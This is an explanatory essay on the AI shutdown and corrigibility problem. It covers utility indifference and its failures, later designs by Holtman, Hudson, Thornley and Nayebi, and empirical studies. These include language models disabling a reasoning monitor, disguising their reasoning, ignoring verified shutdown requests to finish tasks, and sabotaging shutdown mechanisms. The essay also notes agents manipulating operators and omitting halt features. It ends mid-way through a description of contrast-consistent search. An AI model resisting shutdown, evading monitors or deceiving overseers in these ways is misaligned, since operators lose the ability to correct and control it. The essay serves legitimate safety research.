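The agent blocks the button if R is below about 83 and provokes a press if R is above about 101. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will take any available action that makes a press less likely, even at some loss to the agent, if R is low enough. The same holds for actions that make a press more likely if R is high enough. The second case may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately do harm so that its operators press it.

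A reward of 100 seems to solve the problem, but the safe range shrinks if the agent loses less utility by manipulating the button. If blocking or provoking a press reduces its utility by 1 instead of 5, R has to lie between about 97 and 100. The right value also depends on how much the agent expects to gain from the task. Suppose R stays at 100. If luck raises the task's value to 1,000, the agent expects 730 from leaving the button alone and 995 from blocking it. If the task turns out to be worth only 20, the agent expects 44 from leaving the button alone and 91.5 from provoking a press. Designers therefore can't fix the reward in advance and need a rule that adjusts it as the agent's expectations change.

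### Armstrong's 2010 proposal

Armstrong had proposed such a rule five years earlier. According to the utility indifference entry on Arbital, an online reference site, the rule was the first technical proposal for solving any part of the corrigibility problem.

His 2010 forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* puts numbers on his detonator scenario. The human observer's button now triggers a quantum measurement, which sets off the explosives with probability p. The AI can take control of the observer before attempting a takeover, but this extra step raises its chance of failing for some other reason from 1% to 2%. Suppose its designers set the utility of being blown up equal to the utility of success. Ignoring the observer then gives a 99% chance of getting the utility of success, and controlling the observer gives 98%. If the AI attempts a takeover, it therefore leaves the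 observer alone, and if p is close to 1, the explosives almost certainly destroy it.

The measurement looks like a needless complication, but the scheme depends on it. "Act as though there were no explosives" is difficult to define for a machine, whereas "treat result 1 like result 0" is easy. In Armstrong's formal version, the agent's original utility u stays the same in every world where the result is 0. In a world ω where the result is 1, the new utility is

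v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Here E is the set of worlds that share ω's history up to the measurement. U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds in E where the result is 1, and U(E₀) is the average where it is 0. Armstrong proved that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before the measurement whatever the value of p.

His first draft had averaged over all worlds instead of only those with a shared history, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found the flaw. In an example with four equally likely worlds, two have result 0 and utilities 2 and 0, and two have result 1 and utility 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each of the last two worlds, making the four utilities 2, 0, 1 and 1. Both results now average 1. But if the AI learns something that rules out the second and fourth worlds, result 0 has utility 2 and result 1 has utility 1, so the AI is no longer indifferent.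 Matching worlds by their history avoids this, because anything the AI learns before the result then applies equally to both results.

In the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader suggested that an agent indifferent to dying could exploit the rule by buying a lottery ticket and arranging to die if it lost. It would survive only if it won, so it might value death as highly as winning. The reader accepted Armstrong's reply that the agent has already lost the lottery by the time of the measurement. The correction compares dying after a loss with surviving after the same loss, so the agent gains nothing from the plan.

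Other objections in that discussion were stronger. One commenter pointed out that the modified AI would act as though it were certain the result would be 0. It would ignore the explosives but still be deterred by every other countermeasure, so it might cooperate until it was strong enough to defeat them all. Armstrong granted that the explosives might make little difference in that case. He later added, in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), that an indifferent AI has no reason to protect its off-switch and might take it apart for raw materials. He concluded that designers would have to combine indifference with more active measures.

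### The 2015 formula

Soares and colleagues studied a variation on this idea in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁. It then makes an observation o, which includes whether anyone has pressed the button. Finally it takes an action a₂. Their formula leaves out the random measurement and makes the agent indifferent to the press itself:

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if o shows no press

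U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if o shows a press

The correction is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁],

where the vertical bar means "given". The first term is a bonus that compensates the agent for everything it expected to achieve if it kept running. The second takes away whatever it expects to get from U_S, so that a press brings no profit.

The term f has a definite value, although its definition looks circular because f depends on how the agent will behave after a press, and that behaviour depends on U, which contains f. Since f doesn't vary with a₂, it adds the same number to every option and doesn't affect which is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks the a₂ with the highest U_S and shuts down, which meets the first requirement.

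To see what the agent does before it knows about the button, write V(a₁) for E[U_N | no press; a₁], the normal utility it expects from an action if nobody presses. Without a press, its expected utility is V(a₁) by definition. With a press, it is

E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = V(a₁),

since the two U_S terms cancel. If q is the probability of a press, the total is

E[U; a₁] = (1 − q) × V(a₁) + q × V(a₁) = V(a₁).

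The probability of a press no longer appears in the calculation. In the earlier example, this agent leaves the button alone because doing so is worth 100 to it, while blocking the button or provoking a press is worth 95. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any normal utility merely to change the chance of a press.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal introduction to the 2015 paper, compares utility indifference to a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets to keep. Before the toss, the casino adjusts the amount in the blue box to match the red one, so the player should put all the money in the red box and needn't care how the coin lands. The red box stands for the worlds where the shutdown button isn't pressed, and the blue box for the worlds where it is. Both of the formula's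 failures occur because the agent, like the player, completely neglects the blue box.

### The coin and the arm

Suppose the agent will observe a coin toss as well as the button, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch the toss, or it can first build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it only watches, a press has nothing to do with the coin, and

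V(watch) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Given no press, heads is certain:

V(arm) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

So the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and when it does, the arm shuts the agent down. The bonus in f is the average normal utility of the worlds without a press, and the arm has removed every bad outcome from those worlds. The formula therefore gives the agent 10 even when the coin lands tails.

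This breaks the third requirement. The result about costs doesn't prevent it, because that result applies to actions that lower V, and the arm raises V. The same reasoning holds for outcomes that are arbitrarily unlikely, so the agent would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down whenever they failed. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage after every failure so that its operators would press it.

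The second requirement fails in the same way. If the arm already exists and presses the button on heads, then V is 0 while the arm is in place and 5 once the agent removes it. The same problem arises if a person presses the button, so an agent that expects its programmers to shut it down whenever it gets the outcome it prefers has a reason to change the programmers.

Soares and colleagues thought this problem "may be fixable". They compared the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, and which the philosopher David Lewis criticised for recommending that people manage the news. They suggested that the agent might instead reason about counterfactuals, considering what would happen if the button stayed unpressed and the coin fell as it was going to fall anyway. The arm would then be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5,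 no more than watching, so the agent would not build it if doing so lowered its utility even slightly. They left the details to later work.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes this failure differently. In its version, the casino has put a fixed $50 in one box, and the player wants to press the button only after seeing that the coin has landed tails and the other box is empty. That hazard is real, but it arises because nobody updated the compensation after the player saw the result. Soares and colleagues say in a footnote that in longer scenarios the correction must have its own terms for every partial history. This would fix the guide's example but not theirs, because their agent decides to build the arm before the coin lands.

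### Machines that ignore the button

The fourth requirement fails more simply. In one example, the agent is starting a construction project and writing the software that will control the heavy machinery. It can make the machines halt safely after a press, which takes a little extra programming time, or leave that feature out. In this example, U_S is 0 if everything halts and −1,000,000 if the machines keep running.

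| | With the halt feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses, V | 99 | 100 |
| U_S after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correction f | 99 | 1,000,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the feature out. The programmers set an enormous penalty for runaway machinery, but the correction cancels the whole penalty, however large it is. Soares and colleagues state this as a theorem: if one action is even slightly better than another according to V, the agent prefers it, no matter how much worse it is according to U_S if the button is pressed.

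The same argument applies to the agent's own code. The agent would drop its shutdown behaviour when rewriting itself if that saved a moment of computing time. The theorem gives a definite reason for Armstrong's 2010 warning about self-improving AI, although he had thought that such an AI would usually keep the indifference correction as it changed its goals. The agent would have no preference between the safe design and the unsafe one if they scored exactly the same on U_N. That is an improvement on an ordinary agent, which would accept some loss of utility to get rid of the button, but it helps little in engineering, where safety features nearly always use some time or resources.

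Soares and colleagues considered this failure "trickier to fix", because the method relies on compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown. They also traced part of the difficulty to their own requirements. If "otherwise, maximise U_N" means that the agent should act exactly like a U_N-maximiser until someone presses the button, then it must accept the tiny gain and build the disobedient machines, since a true U_N-maximiser would. The fourth requirement forbids this. The agent also can't put protecting its shutdown behaviour above everything else, because it might then use vast resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. The five requirements don't specify how much normal utility the agent should give up for this protection, so someone has to decide.

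### How far the refutation reaches

The proofs by Soares and colleagues cover one formula in one small model and do not establish a general impossibility theorem. Beyond that, they wrote only that it "seems possible" that no simple combination of the same form would meet the requirements. They also suggested that a solution might have to give up utility maximisation altogether.

The result applies to more than the exact formula. Both failures occur because the agent chooses its first action by maximising V. An agent with any other utility function that led to the same choices would also build the arm and leave out the halt feature. To avoid these failures, a proposal has to change what the agent does before the button is pressed, which means interpreting the fifth requirement more loosely.

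Armstrong's original version handles the coin example differently. In Armstrong's 2015 account, the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event that the agent can't influence almost always lets the signal through but very occasionally blocks it. The agent is indifferent between those two results. If it builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the correction compares a signal that gets through after tails with one that is blocked after tails. Normal utility is 0 in the second case, so the arm is worth 5 and the trick fails, for the same reason that the lottery plan failed in 2010. The coin example therefore refutes the 2015 variation but not the older proposal on this point.

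The older proposal has another defect, which Soares and colleagues mention briefly. The agent always acts as if it falsely believed the signal will be blocked, so it should accept bets on that at terrible odds. The 2015 agent has a similar weakness. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* points out that if this agent wanted paperclips, it would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does, even when a press is almost certain.

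The two 2015 papers differ on whether the original version also avoids the problem of disobedient machines. Soares and colleagues write that it does. Armstrong, who co-wrote that paper, lists the problem in the other one among the outstanding issues with indifference and says that a small tweak might resolve it, but doesn't give the tweak. His own formula suggests that the problem remains. When the agent switches goals, he subtracts the value it expects under the new goal and adds the value it would have expected under the old one, which is the same refund as before. He accepts a closely related consequence, that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls it a feature of the setup that may still be undesirable.

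Readers can easily lose these distinctions. Arbital's entry describes Armstrong's 2010 proposal as a correction equal to the best expected normal utility minus the best expected shutdown utility, without mentioning the random event. It then says the proposal is now believed to be flawed, because a self-modifying agent would not keep its shutdown function. The original proposal probably has this flaw too, but anyone who learned of it from this entry would not know that it contained an answer to the lottery trick.

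The problem statement has held up better than the formula. Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by the five requirements, and other researchers have since proved broader negative results. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents who meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent with consistent preferences can both always refuse to give anything up to change the chance of shutdown and always choose sensibly between bets that leave that chance unchanged. Its author notes that the shutdown problem may still be solvable, since a safe agent might break one of the two conditions in a limited and harmless way.

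## Whether later corrigibility designs repaired indifference

MIRI now draws a larger conclusion from the failure of utility indifference than the 2015 paper did. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI calls corrigibility "anti-natural". Solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and in MIRI's view the kind of thinking that gets around a technical obstacle will also get around a programmer's safeguards. MIRI expects any exception that designers try to make for programmers' corrections to be fragile.

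Much of MIRI's confidence rests on failed attempts to design corrigible AI. Raemon, who worked on the book's website, reposted passages about this on the forum LessWrong as *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (September 2025). He recalled a draft saying that the intuitions MIRI gained from this research were the real reason it was so confident. MIRI had held workshops with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody came up with a really good idea. MIRI grants that this doesn't exhaust the subject, since the world has put far more effort into string theory. But it argues that if there were a natural design for an AI that lets people fix their mistakes, some simple version of it should have turned up in small models.

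Koen Holtman, who has written several mathematical papers on corrigibility, says instead that the 2015 paper launched a "myth" that corrigibility is extremely hard. He points out that MIRI has proved that one approach failed, but not that the others must. He thinks it failed because Soares and colleagues used a conditional probability to calculate something that called for a causal counterfactual.

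### The counterfactual repair

Holtman means the flaw illustrated by the mechanical arm that presses the button whenever a coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm raises the agent's compensation.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes learning a fact from making it true. P(tails | no press) is the probability of tails once we learn that the button stayed up. With the arm in place, it is 0. P(tails | do(no press)) is the probability of tails if someone holds the button up. It remains 0.5, because holding the button doesn't affect the coin.

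Changing the one term in the formula isn't quite enough. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails 0, so its normal utility with the button held up averages 5. If the agent receives that average as compensation whenever the arm presses the button, building the arm is worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5,

which still beats the 5 it gets from watching the toss. The compensation also has to depend on what has happened by the time of the press. If h stands for that history, including the result of the toss, the repaired correction is

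f(h) = E[U_N | do(no press); h] − E[U_S | press; h].

After tails, the agent would have got nothing even with the button held up, so it receives nothing. The arm is now worth 5, the same as watching, so the agent has no reason to build it.

Soares and colleagues had already suggested counterfactuals and left the details to others, so they and Holtman largely agree about this flaw. Their dispute is over what remains after someone fixes it.

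### A traveller with two destinations

In the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's resources, one commenter took the account of failed attempts as a challenge, came up with a scheme within minutes and could not find a flaw in it. Another researcher suggested comparing the scheme with Armstrong's papers, and it turned out to be very similar to utility indifference, with a known adjustment that removes the incentive to manage the news.

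The commenter explained the scheme with an example of two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge, and when he arrives he will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight. Alice carries a transmitter with a button. If anyone presses it, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and his pay changes by whatever amount keeps his expected reward the same.

Suppose it is 11 p.m., and Bob is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 minutes from the cathedral. Without a press, he expects 60 − 20 = £40. If Alice presses the button now, he expects 60 − 30 = £30 for reaching the cathedral plus £10 in compensation, again £40. The two totals match wherever he is and however the traffic changes, because the compensation is based on conditions at the moment of the press. Bob therefore has no reason to grab the transmitter, hide from Alice or persuade her to press.

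But Bob won't prepare for a press either. The commenter says he "won't spare even one second". Suppose the direct route takes 20 minutes, and a route one minute longer passes close to the cathedral. If Alice presses when Bob is halfway along the direct route, he is 35 minutes from the cathedral. On the longer route he would be 12 minutes away at that moment, so he would get there 23 minutes sooner. Bob still takes the direct route, because it is worth £40 to him whether or not she presses, while the longer one is worth £39.

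The agent fails the fourth requirement from 2015 here for the same reason as before, when it left the halt feature out of its machines to save a little time. The counterfactual repair doesn't help, because the agent reasons correctly about what happens if nobody presses the button but gives no weight to what happens if somebody does.

The commenter thought the scheme fully solved the narrow problem of switching goals without giving the AI an incentive to control the button, and wondered why MIRI presents that problem as open. Part of the reason is that MIRI, in its resources, asks for two things that Bob's scheme doesn't guarantee. The AI should leave the goal-switching code alone even if it could edit it, and should put the same button on any robots it builds.

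### How much the failed attempts prove

MIRI appears to have an answer to schemes of this kind. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* presents a dialogue in which a computer scientist proposes one fix after another. The last is described only as "some other clever idea", and MIRI replies that it amounts to making the AI believe nobody can press the button. Such an AI would terrify its user after every setback, so the user would press the button whenever something had gone wrong. Since the AI believes presses are impossible, it would conclude that setbacks are impossible too.

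This is the mechanical arm example with a frightened person in place of the arm. The objection works against the 2015 formula, but not against an agent that considers what would happen if the button stayed up regardless of the user's fear, because the setback would still have happened in that case. A reader in the thread made this point about a proposal by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, which also uses interventions instead of conditional probabilities. MIRI doesn't say which clever idea it has in mind, so it may have meant only the 2015 formula. Readers who conclude that the objection defeats every kind of indifference will have been misled.

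MIRI's broader argument doesn't depend on any one scheme. MIRI regrets having described the problem in terms of shutdown, because the real question was how an AI can keep learning what people want. Such an AI might remove the machinery that adjusts its preferences, manipulate people into stating preferences that are easy to satisfy, or predict what it will eventually learn and ignore anyone who later says there has been a mistake. Bob's compensation partly addresses the first two problems but does little about the third, where the difficulty lies in the learning process rather than in a single button press.

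Other participants doubted that a few failures in one kind of model justify so much confidence. One argued that a mature field would have produced about twenty papers, each relaxing the assumptions differently and showing how to escape the impossibility results. Jan Kulveit objected to the assumption that a capable agent maximises expected utility. He wrote that humans, companies and language models don't behave that way, and that the theory ignores the resources real agents need for computation. A defender replied that expected utility is the best available theory of rational agents and has been very useful in economics. That is a fair reason to take its warnings seriously, but the theory fits current AI systems poorly, so it gives weak grounds for near-certainty about future ones.

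Max Harms, who proposed building agents whose only goal is corrigibility, took a position in between. He agrees with MIRI that corrigibility works against drives, such as self-preservation, that are useful for almost any goal. He also thinks that an agent close to corrigible might help its makers correct it further, in which case training would tend to make it more corrigible. He doesn't know which tendency is stronger and can't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure. His own hopes depend on several conditions, and he wrote that he wouldn't stake even his career on all of them holding.

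### Methods descended from indifference

Several later researchers have built on the idea behind indifference, though some depend on it more than others.

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke reworked indifference in a 2017 paper on managing agents' rewards, separating three goals that earlier discussions had not distinguished. The first is to make rewards depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence it. The second is to make an agent act as though some event could never happen, as Armstrong's 2010 scheme did with the explosives. The third is to have an agent switch reward functions as though it had never expected the change, like Bob on his way to the bridge. The paper fully qualifies as dependent reuse because its methods consist of compensations and imagined alternatives like those in the original proposal.

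Safe interruptibility, which Laurent Orseau and Armstrong introduced in 2016, applies a similar idea to learning. Their example is a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person has to interrupt the outdoor work and bring the robot in, and the robot may learn from this to stay indoors. Suppose a day of carrying is worth 10, a day of sorting 7, and an interrupted day 0, and that half of the days outside end in an interruption. Two standard learning rules estimate the value of going outside differently. Sarsa updates its estimate towards

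r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, γ a discount on the future, s′ the next situation and a′ the action that actually followed. Interruptions count as actions that followed, so the estimate settles near 5 and the robot stays indoors. Q-learning updates towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the value of the best action available next, whether or not anyone let the robot take it. Its estimate stays near 10, so the robot keeps going outside and learns nothing from the interruptions that would make it avoid them.

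Holtman regards this as another version of Armstrong's indifference methods, but it is a weaker example of later work that depends on them. Q-learning is much older than utility indifference and would have this property even if nobody had proposed indifference. Researchers learned from indifference why the property matters, which gave them a reason to look for it in other algorithms. The work also doesn't explain how to build and protect the interruption mechanism. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), Hudson adds that the approach works only if the situations the agent considers include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. An agent that has read its own documentation could not meet that condition, although the warehouse robot could.

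Holtman's papers go furthest in completing the original programme. In 2020 he added a term to the agent's utility function that cancels the expected effect of a change of goal, and worked out, with proofs, the details that Armstrong had left open. Without this term, the agent has its old reasons to resist the change. In a later paper, he constructs equivalent agents with a method he calls counterfactual planning. The agent acts in the real world, where people can change its goal, but chooses its actions by planning in an imagined world where they can't.

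He also claims that most model-based reinforcement learning systems, which plan with an explicit model of their environment, are already corrigible in roughly this sense. If so, such systems get this safety property with almost no tradeoff. The claim depends on a separate planner whose imagined world designers can specify. A chatbot trained on human text has no such component, and whatever it has learned about its operators and its off-switch can affect everything it does. Hudson thinks Holtman's construction has much the same limitation as safe interruptibility.

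### Hudson's reward rule

Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation, first published in 2025 and revised in August 2026, is meant to avoid that limitation. It turns almost any goal into a corrigible version, and its first step, unexpectedly, is to let the agent refuse shutdown.

Hudson uses a small grid where an agent must reach a target and, on the way, crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button off to one side disables these requests. The agent has four possible actions, since it can go directly or by way of the button, and can accept or refuse a request on either route. With the values used earlier for the shutdown problem (100 for reaching the target, a 30% chance of a request and a penalty of 5 for the detour), accepting requests on the direct route is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70.

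The new reward for an action is

R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ if i = 1, and Q_G(s, a₀) if i = 0.

Here s is the current situation, a is the route, and i is 1 if the agent accepts requests and 0 if it refuses them. Q_G(s, a₀) is the expected total reward under the original goal G if the agent takes this route, refuses every request and keeps pursuing G, and δ is a small bonus for accepting. With δ = 1, the four actions compare as follows.

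| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under Hudson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 100 | 100 |
| Direct route, accept | 70 | 101 |
| Button first, refuse | 95 | 95 |
| Button first, accept | 95 | 96 |

The original agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If designers only banned refusal, it would go to the button first, since 95 is more than 70. Under the new rule, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. The rule calculates the reward for each route as though the agent would refuse, so the agent gains nothing by disabling the requests. The bonus then makes accepting the better choice.

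The agent must also maximize only its immediate reward. Otherwise it would have an incentive to stay in operation and collect more rewards later. It can still take long-term results into account, because each immediate reward is a forecast of them. But maximizing immediate reward isn't enough on its own, because an agent rewarded with only the original value of each action would make the same choices as the original agent, including any visits to the button.

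The rule also removes the incentive to build the mechanical arm, without using Pearl's notation. When the arm presses the button after tails, the forecast is conditional on the agent refusing to shut down and carrying on with a result worth nothing. The arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching the toss, or less if building it takes any resources. In Hudson's scheme, the agent can actually refuse, so it can learn from experience what would happen without a shutdown. This is probably the most useful change to the older idea, because a counterfactual that the agent has never encountered is hard to learn.

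Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and loses no performance before the first update request arrives. The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The original goal must not value its own preservation for its own sake.
- The same action must have the same results whichever goal the agent has. This fails if people treat agents differently according to their goals, though Hudson expects that people would cooperate more with a corrigible one.
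- Refusing must be free, and every other way of blocking an update must cost at least a little. If some other way is free, the agent has no reason to avoid it.
- Updates must come through channels that the designers have designated. The agent may resist changes from anywhere else.

In practice the agent also needs accurate forecasts, so Hudson proposes using a second output of the same neural network, called a critic, to predict Q_G(s, a₀). The critic has to learn what happens after a refusal while the agent is learning not to refuse, so Hudson suggests making some accepted updates fail to take effect during training.

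The basic rule still doesn't meet the fourth requirement. An agent choosing software for heavy machinery would score 99 with a halt feature and 100 without it, so it would leave the feature out. To address this, Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates, and penalizes it for creating incorrigible ones. The penalty is larger than the whole range of possible values. Values in this example run from 0 to 100, so a penalty of 101 reduces the score of the unsafe choice to −1.

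The extension works if the designers already know which actions create incorrigible agents. Hudson calls the model "stylized" and suggests that in the short term the list of such actions could consist of those that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. A human instructor could check for that, but an agent might also create an incorrigible agent by writing an ordinary program, hiring a contractor or changing a setting in some other system. Hudson gives the agent a reason to prefer safe machines, which the 2015 formula did not, but leaves open how to recognise unsafe ones.

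One of Hudson's other theorems gives MIRI some support. If an agent with a sufficiently rich choice of actions is to let people interrupt it in the middle of an action, its reward must depend only on the situation and the action it selects, not on what happens next. An agent rewarded for results will sometimes have reason to avoid an interruption. This strict kind of corrigibility therefore conflicts with pursuing outcomes directly, as MIRI says. But Hudson's agent is rewarded based on forecasts of outcomes, so the theorem doesn't show that it must be less capable.

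### Incomplete preferences and ranked objectives

An indifferent agent values shutdown and continued operation equally. Elliott Thornley, who had proved some of the negative results about shutdown, instead proposes agents that don't compare the two. They have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. If an agent is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one, a small improvement to either makes the agent prefer it, but Thornley's agent would still have no preference between them.

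Suppose an agent achieves 40 if its operators shut it down early and 100 if they don't. Blocking the button costs 5 in either case and cuts the chance of an early shutdown from 30% to 1%. For an ordinary agent,

leave the button alone: 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 82

block it: 0.01 × 35 + 0.99 × 95 = 94.4

so it blocks the button. Thornley proves that, together with some other conditions, his restriction on preferences leads an agent to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. His agent sees that blocking reduces 40 to 35 in the short case and 100 to 95 in the long one, so it leaves the button alone.

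This route avoids the impossibility result for agents with consistent preferences by giving up one of its premises, that an agent can always rank two options. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that incomplete preferences don't determine what an agent does, so designers must add a decision rule, and only some rules keep the agent safe. Hudson objects that Thornley's agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. If the command has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the agent may plan for that case at the expense of more likely ones. Hudson thinks this can reduce performance and undermine corrigibility.

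Nayebi's proposal is closer to what Soares and colleagues asked for. It gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on a higher objective. If leaving a halt feature out of a machine would damage people's access to the switch, the agent includes the feature, however much time omitting it would save. Nayebi also proves a bound on the chance of a safety violation when the agent learns each objective with a small error. The proposal doesn't rely on compensation, so it is an alternative to indifference rather than a development of it.

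The drawback is that the agent must give up some of its task whenever a higher objective requires it. In June 2026 the philosopher David Thorstad argued that solutions to the shutdown problem sacrifice too much performance. The objection is strongest against a design like Nayebi's, where low impact always takes priority over the task, and Hudson raises it against Thornley's. It is weaker against indifference and the basic corrigibility transformation, whose agents pursue their tasks before the button is pressed just as the original agents would if nobody could shut them down.

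But those agents avoid losing performance by neglecting what happens after a press. Bob saves a minute because he ignores the cathedral, and the construction agent saves programming time because it ignores runaway machines. An agent that prepares for shutdown has to use some time or resources to do so. Designers can reduce this loss by finding precautions that take little effort, but no formula can both require precautions and guarantee that they never slow the agent down. A small loss of performance therefore doesn't show that a design has failed, and it is more useful to ask how much protection the design provides in return for each loss.

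### Proofs on paper and habits from training

All these proofs concern an agent that already has the right goal or decision procedure. Companies train language models by rewarding behaviour, rather than writing goals into them, and hope that the models learn what was intended. But a model can behave corrigibly in training for many reasons. MIRI expects training to produce rough substitutes for corrigibility that look good in tests but fail once the AI is much more capable.

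A correct formula would still be worth having. MIRI compares training without one to teaching addition from a few sums without knowing the general rule, so that nobody can say which examples to include or how to test whether the pupil has understood. In a forum exchange with Holtman, another researcher said that a solution for utility functions would be a big deal, since MIRI had failed to find one, but would leave open how a training procedure produces a particular kind of model. Holtman answered that his later papers explain the connection to machine learning more clearly, and that until advanced AI exists, both optimists and pessimists can only speculate about how hard it will be to make it corrigible. His optimism also depends on governments banning some dangerous designs.

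Hudson trained small agents with the transformed reward. In one grid, two kinds of tile could shut the agent down, but only one was a designated channel. The agent was meant to disable the other kind and accept requests from the designated one. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while agents trained with an ordinary reward, extra rewards for updates or forced acceptance almost never did. In a second grid, where agents picked fruit and could receive a new goal, large rewards for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, although those agents sometimes passed up ripe fruit to look for an update.

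Hudson tested three language models without training them, using programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. In the prompt, Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw they meant to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When they were given the transformed goal, that rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, which fits the theory, because the transformation makes an agent accept correction without improving its original goal.

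This shows that language models can follow a description of the transformed goal. Hudson's three conditions did not include a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which might have worked just as well. The result also doesn't show whether a model would keep the goal after further training or when its prompt didn't mention it.

Meanwhile, ordinary training has made language models fairly obedient about shutdown without any of these formulas. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, measured this in *ShutdownMod* by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work. They used two programming benchmarks and a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, and varied the wording and timing of the request. The agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. In 63,000 trials of seven models,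 0.8% of responses failed to comply on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the real sessions.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials in every setting, while the open model Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of trials on the benchmark where compliance was harder. Some models checked the signature, confirmed it was genuine and carried on anyway. They often explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

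Much also depends on whether an agent can tell who is asking. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the same benchmark rose from 0% to 23.0% and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. They then hid shutdown requests, which the agents should have ignored, in files the agents read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 such requests, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. An agent that obeys any shutdown request it reads is easy to sabotage, so a designer needs a trustworthy channel for requests as well as an agent willing to stop. Hudson's theory and most of the other designs assume that such a channel exists.

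These results make it harder to argue that corrigibility is already out of reach. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought companies could keep models corrigible for a long time by training harder. If the corrigibility training a model needs doubles each time its tasks double in length, while total training grows by 50%, corrigibility's share of training would have to rise about 18-fold over ten doublings. The participant thought this feasible but still put at least a 15% chance on corrigibility getting much worse by the time AI has made the economy ten times larger. The growth rates are guesses, and the calculation assumes that adding more of the same training will keep working.

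The ShutdownMod trials also test only the first of the five requirements, that the agent shuts down when asked. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. The evidence on whether models prevent shutdown is less settled. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish their tasks. Neel Nanda investigated and concluded that the models were mostly confused about which instruction took priority. A Palisade researcher replied on LessWrong that some models sabotaged the mechanism even when explicitly told which instruction took priority, and that moving this explanation from the user's prompt to the developer's made sabotage more common.

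## Contrast-consistent search and why it was not a truth detector

Researchers couldn't settle the dispute over sabotaged shutdowns by asking the models what they had understood, because a misbehaving model's explanation may also be false. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) was meant to avoid relying on a model's own account by using its activations to identify what it takes to be true.

The larger hope was that the method would work on models that know more than people do. In his companion post to the 2022 paper, Collin Burns imagined a model trained on dated news articles until it could predict future news very well. People couldn't check its claims, but a method that needs no labels works the same way whether or not anyone knows the answer. Burns therefore thought that success on ordinary questions would be some evidence that the method would also succeed on questions beyond human ability.

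### From a question to a verdict

CCS starts from contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one text in each pair is true, and CCS doesn't require anyone to know which.

Burns and colleagues ran both texts through a language model and recorded the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻), usually at the last token. These differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts, μ⁺, from each "Yes" text, and treated the "No" texts the same way:

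φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

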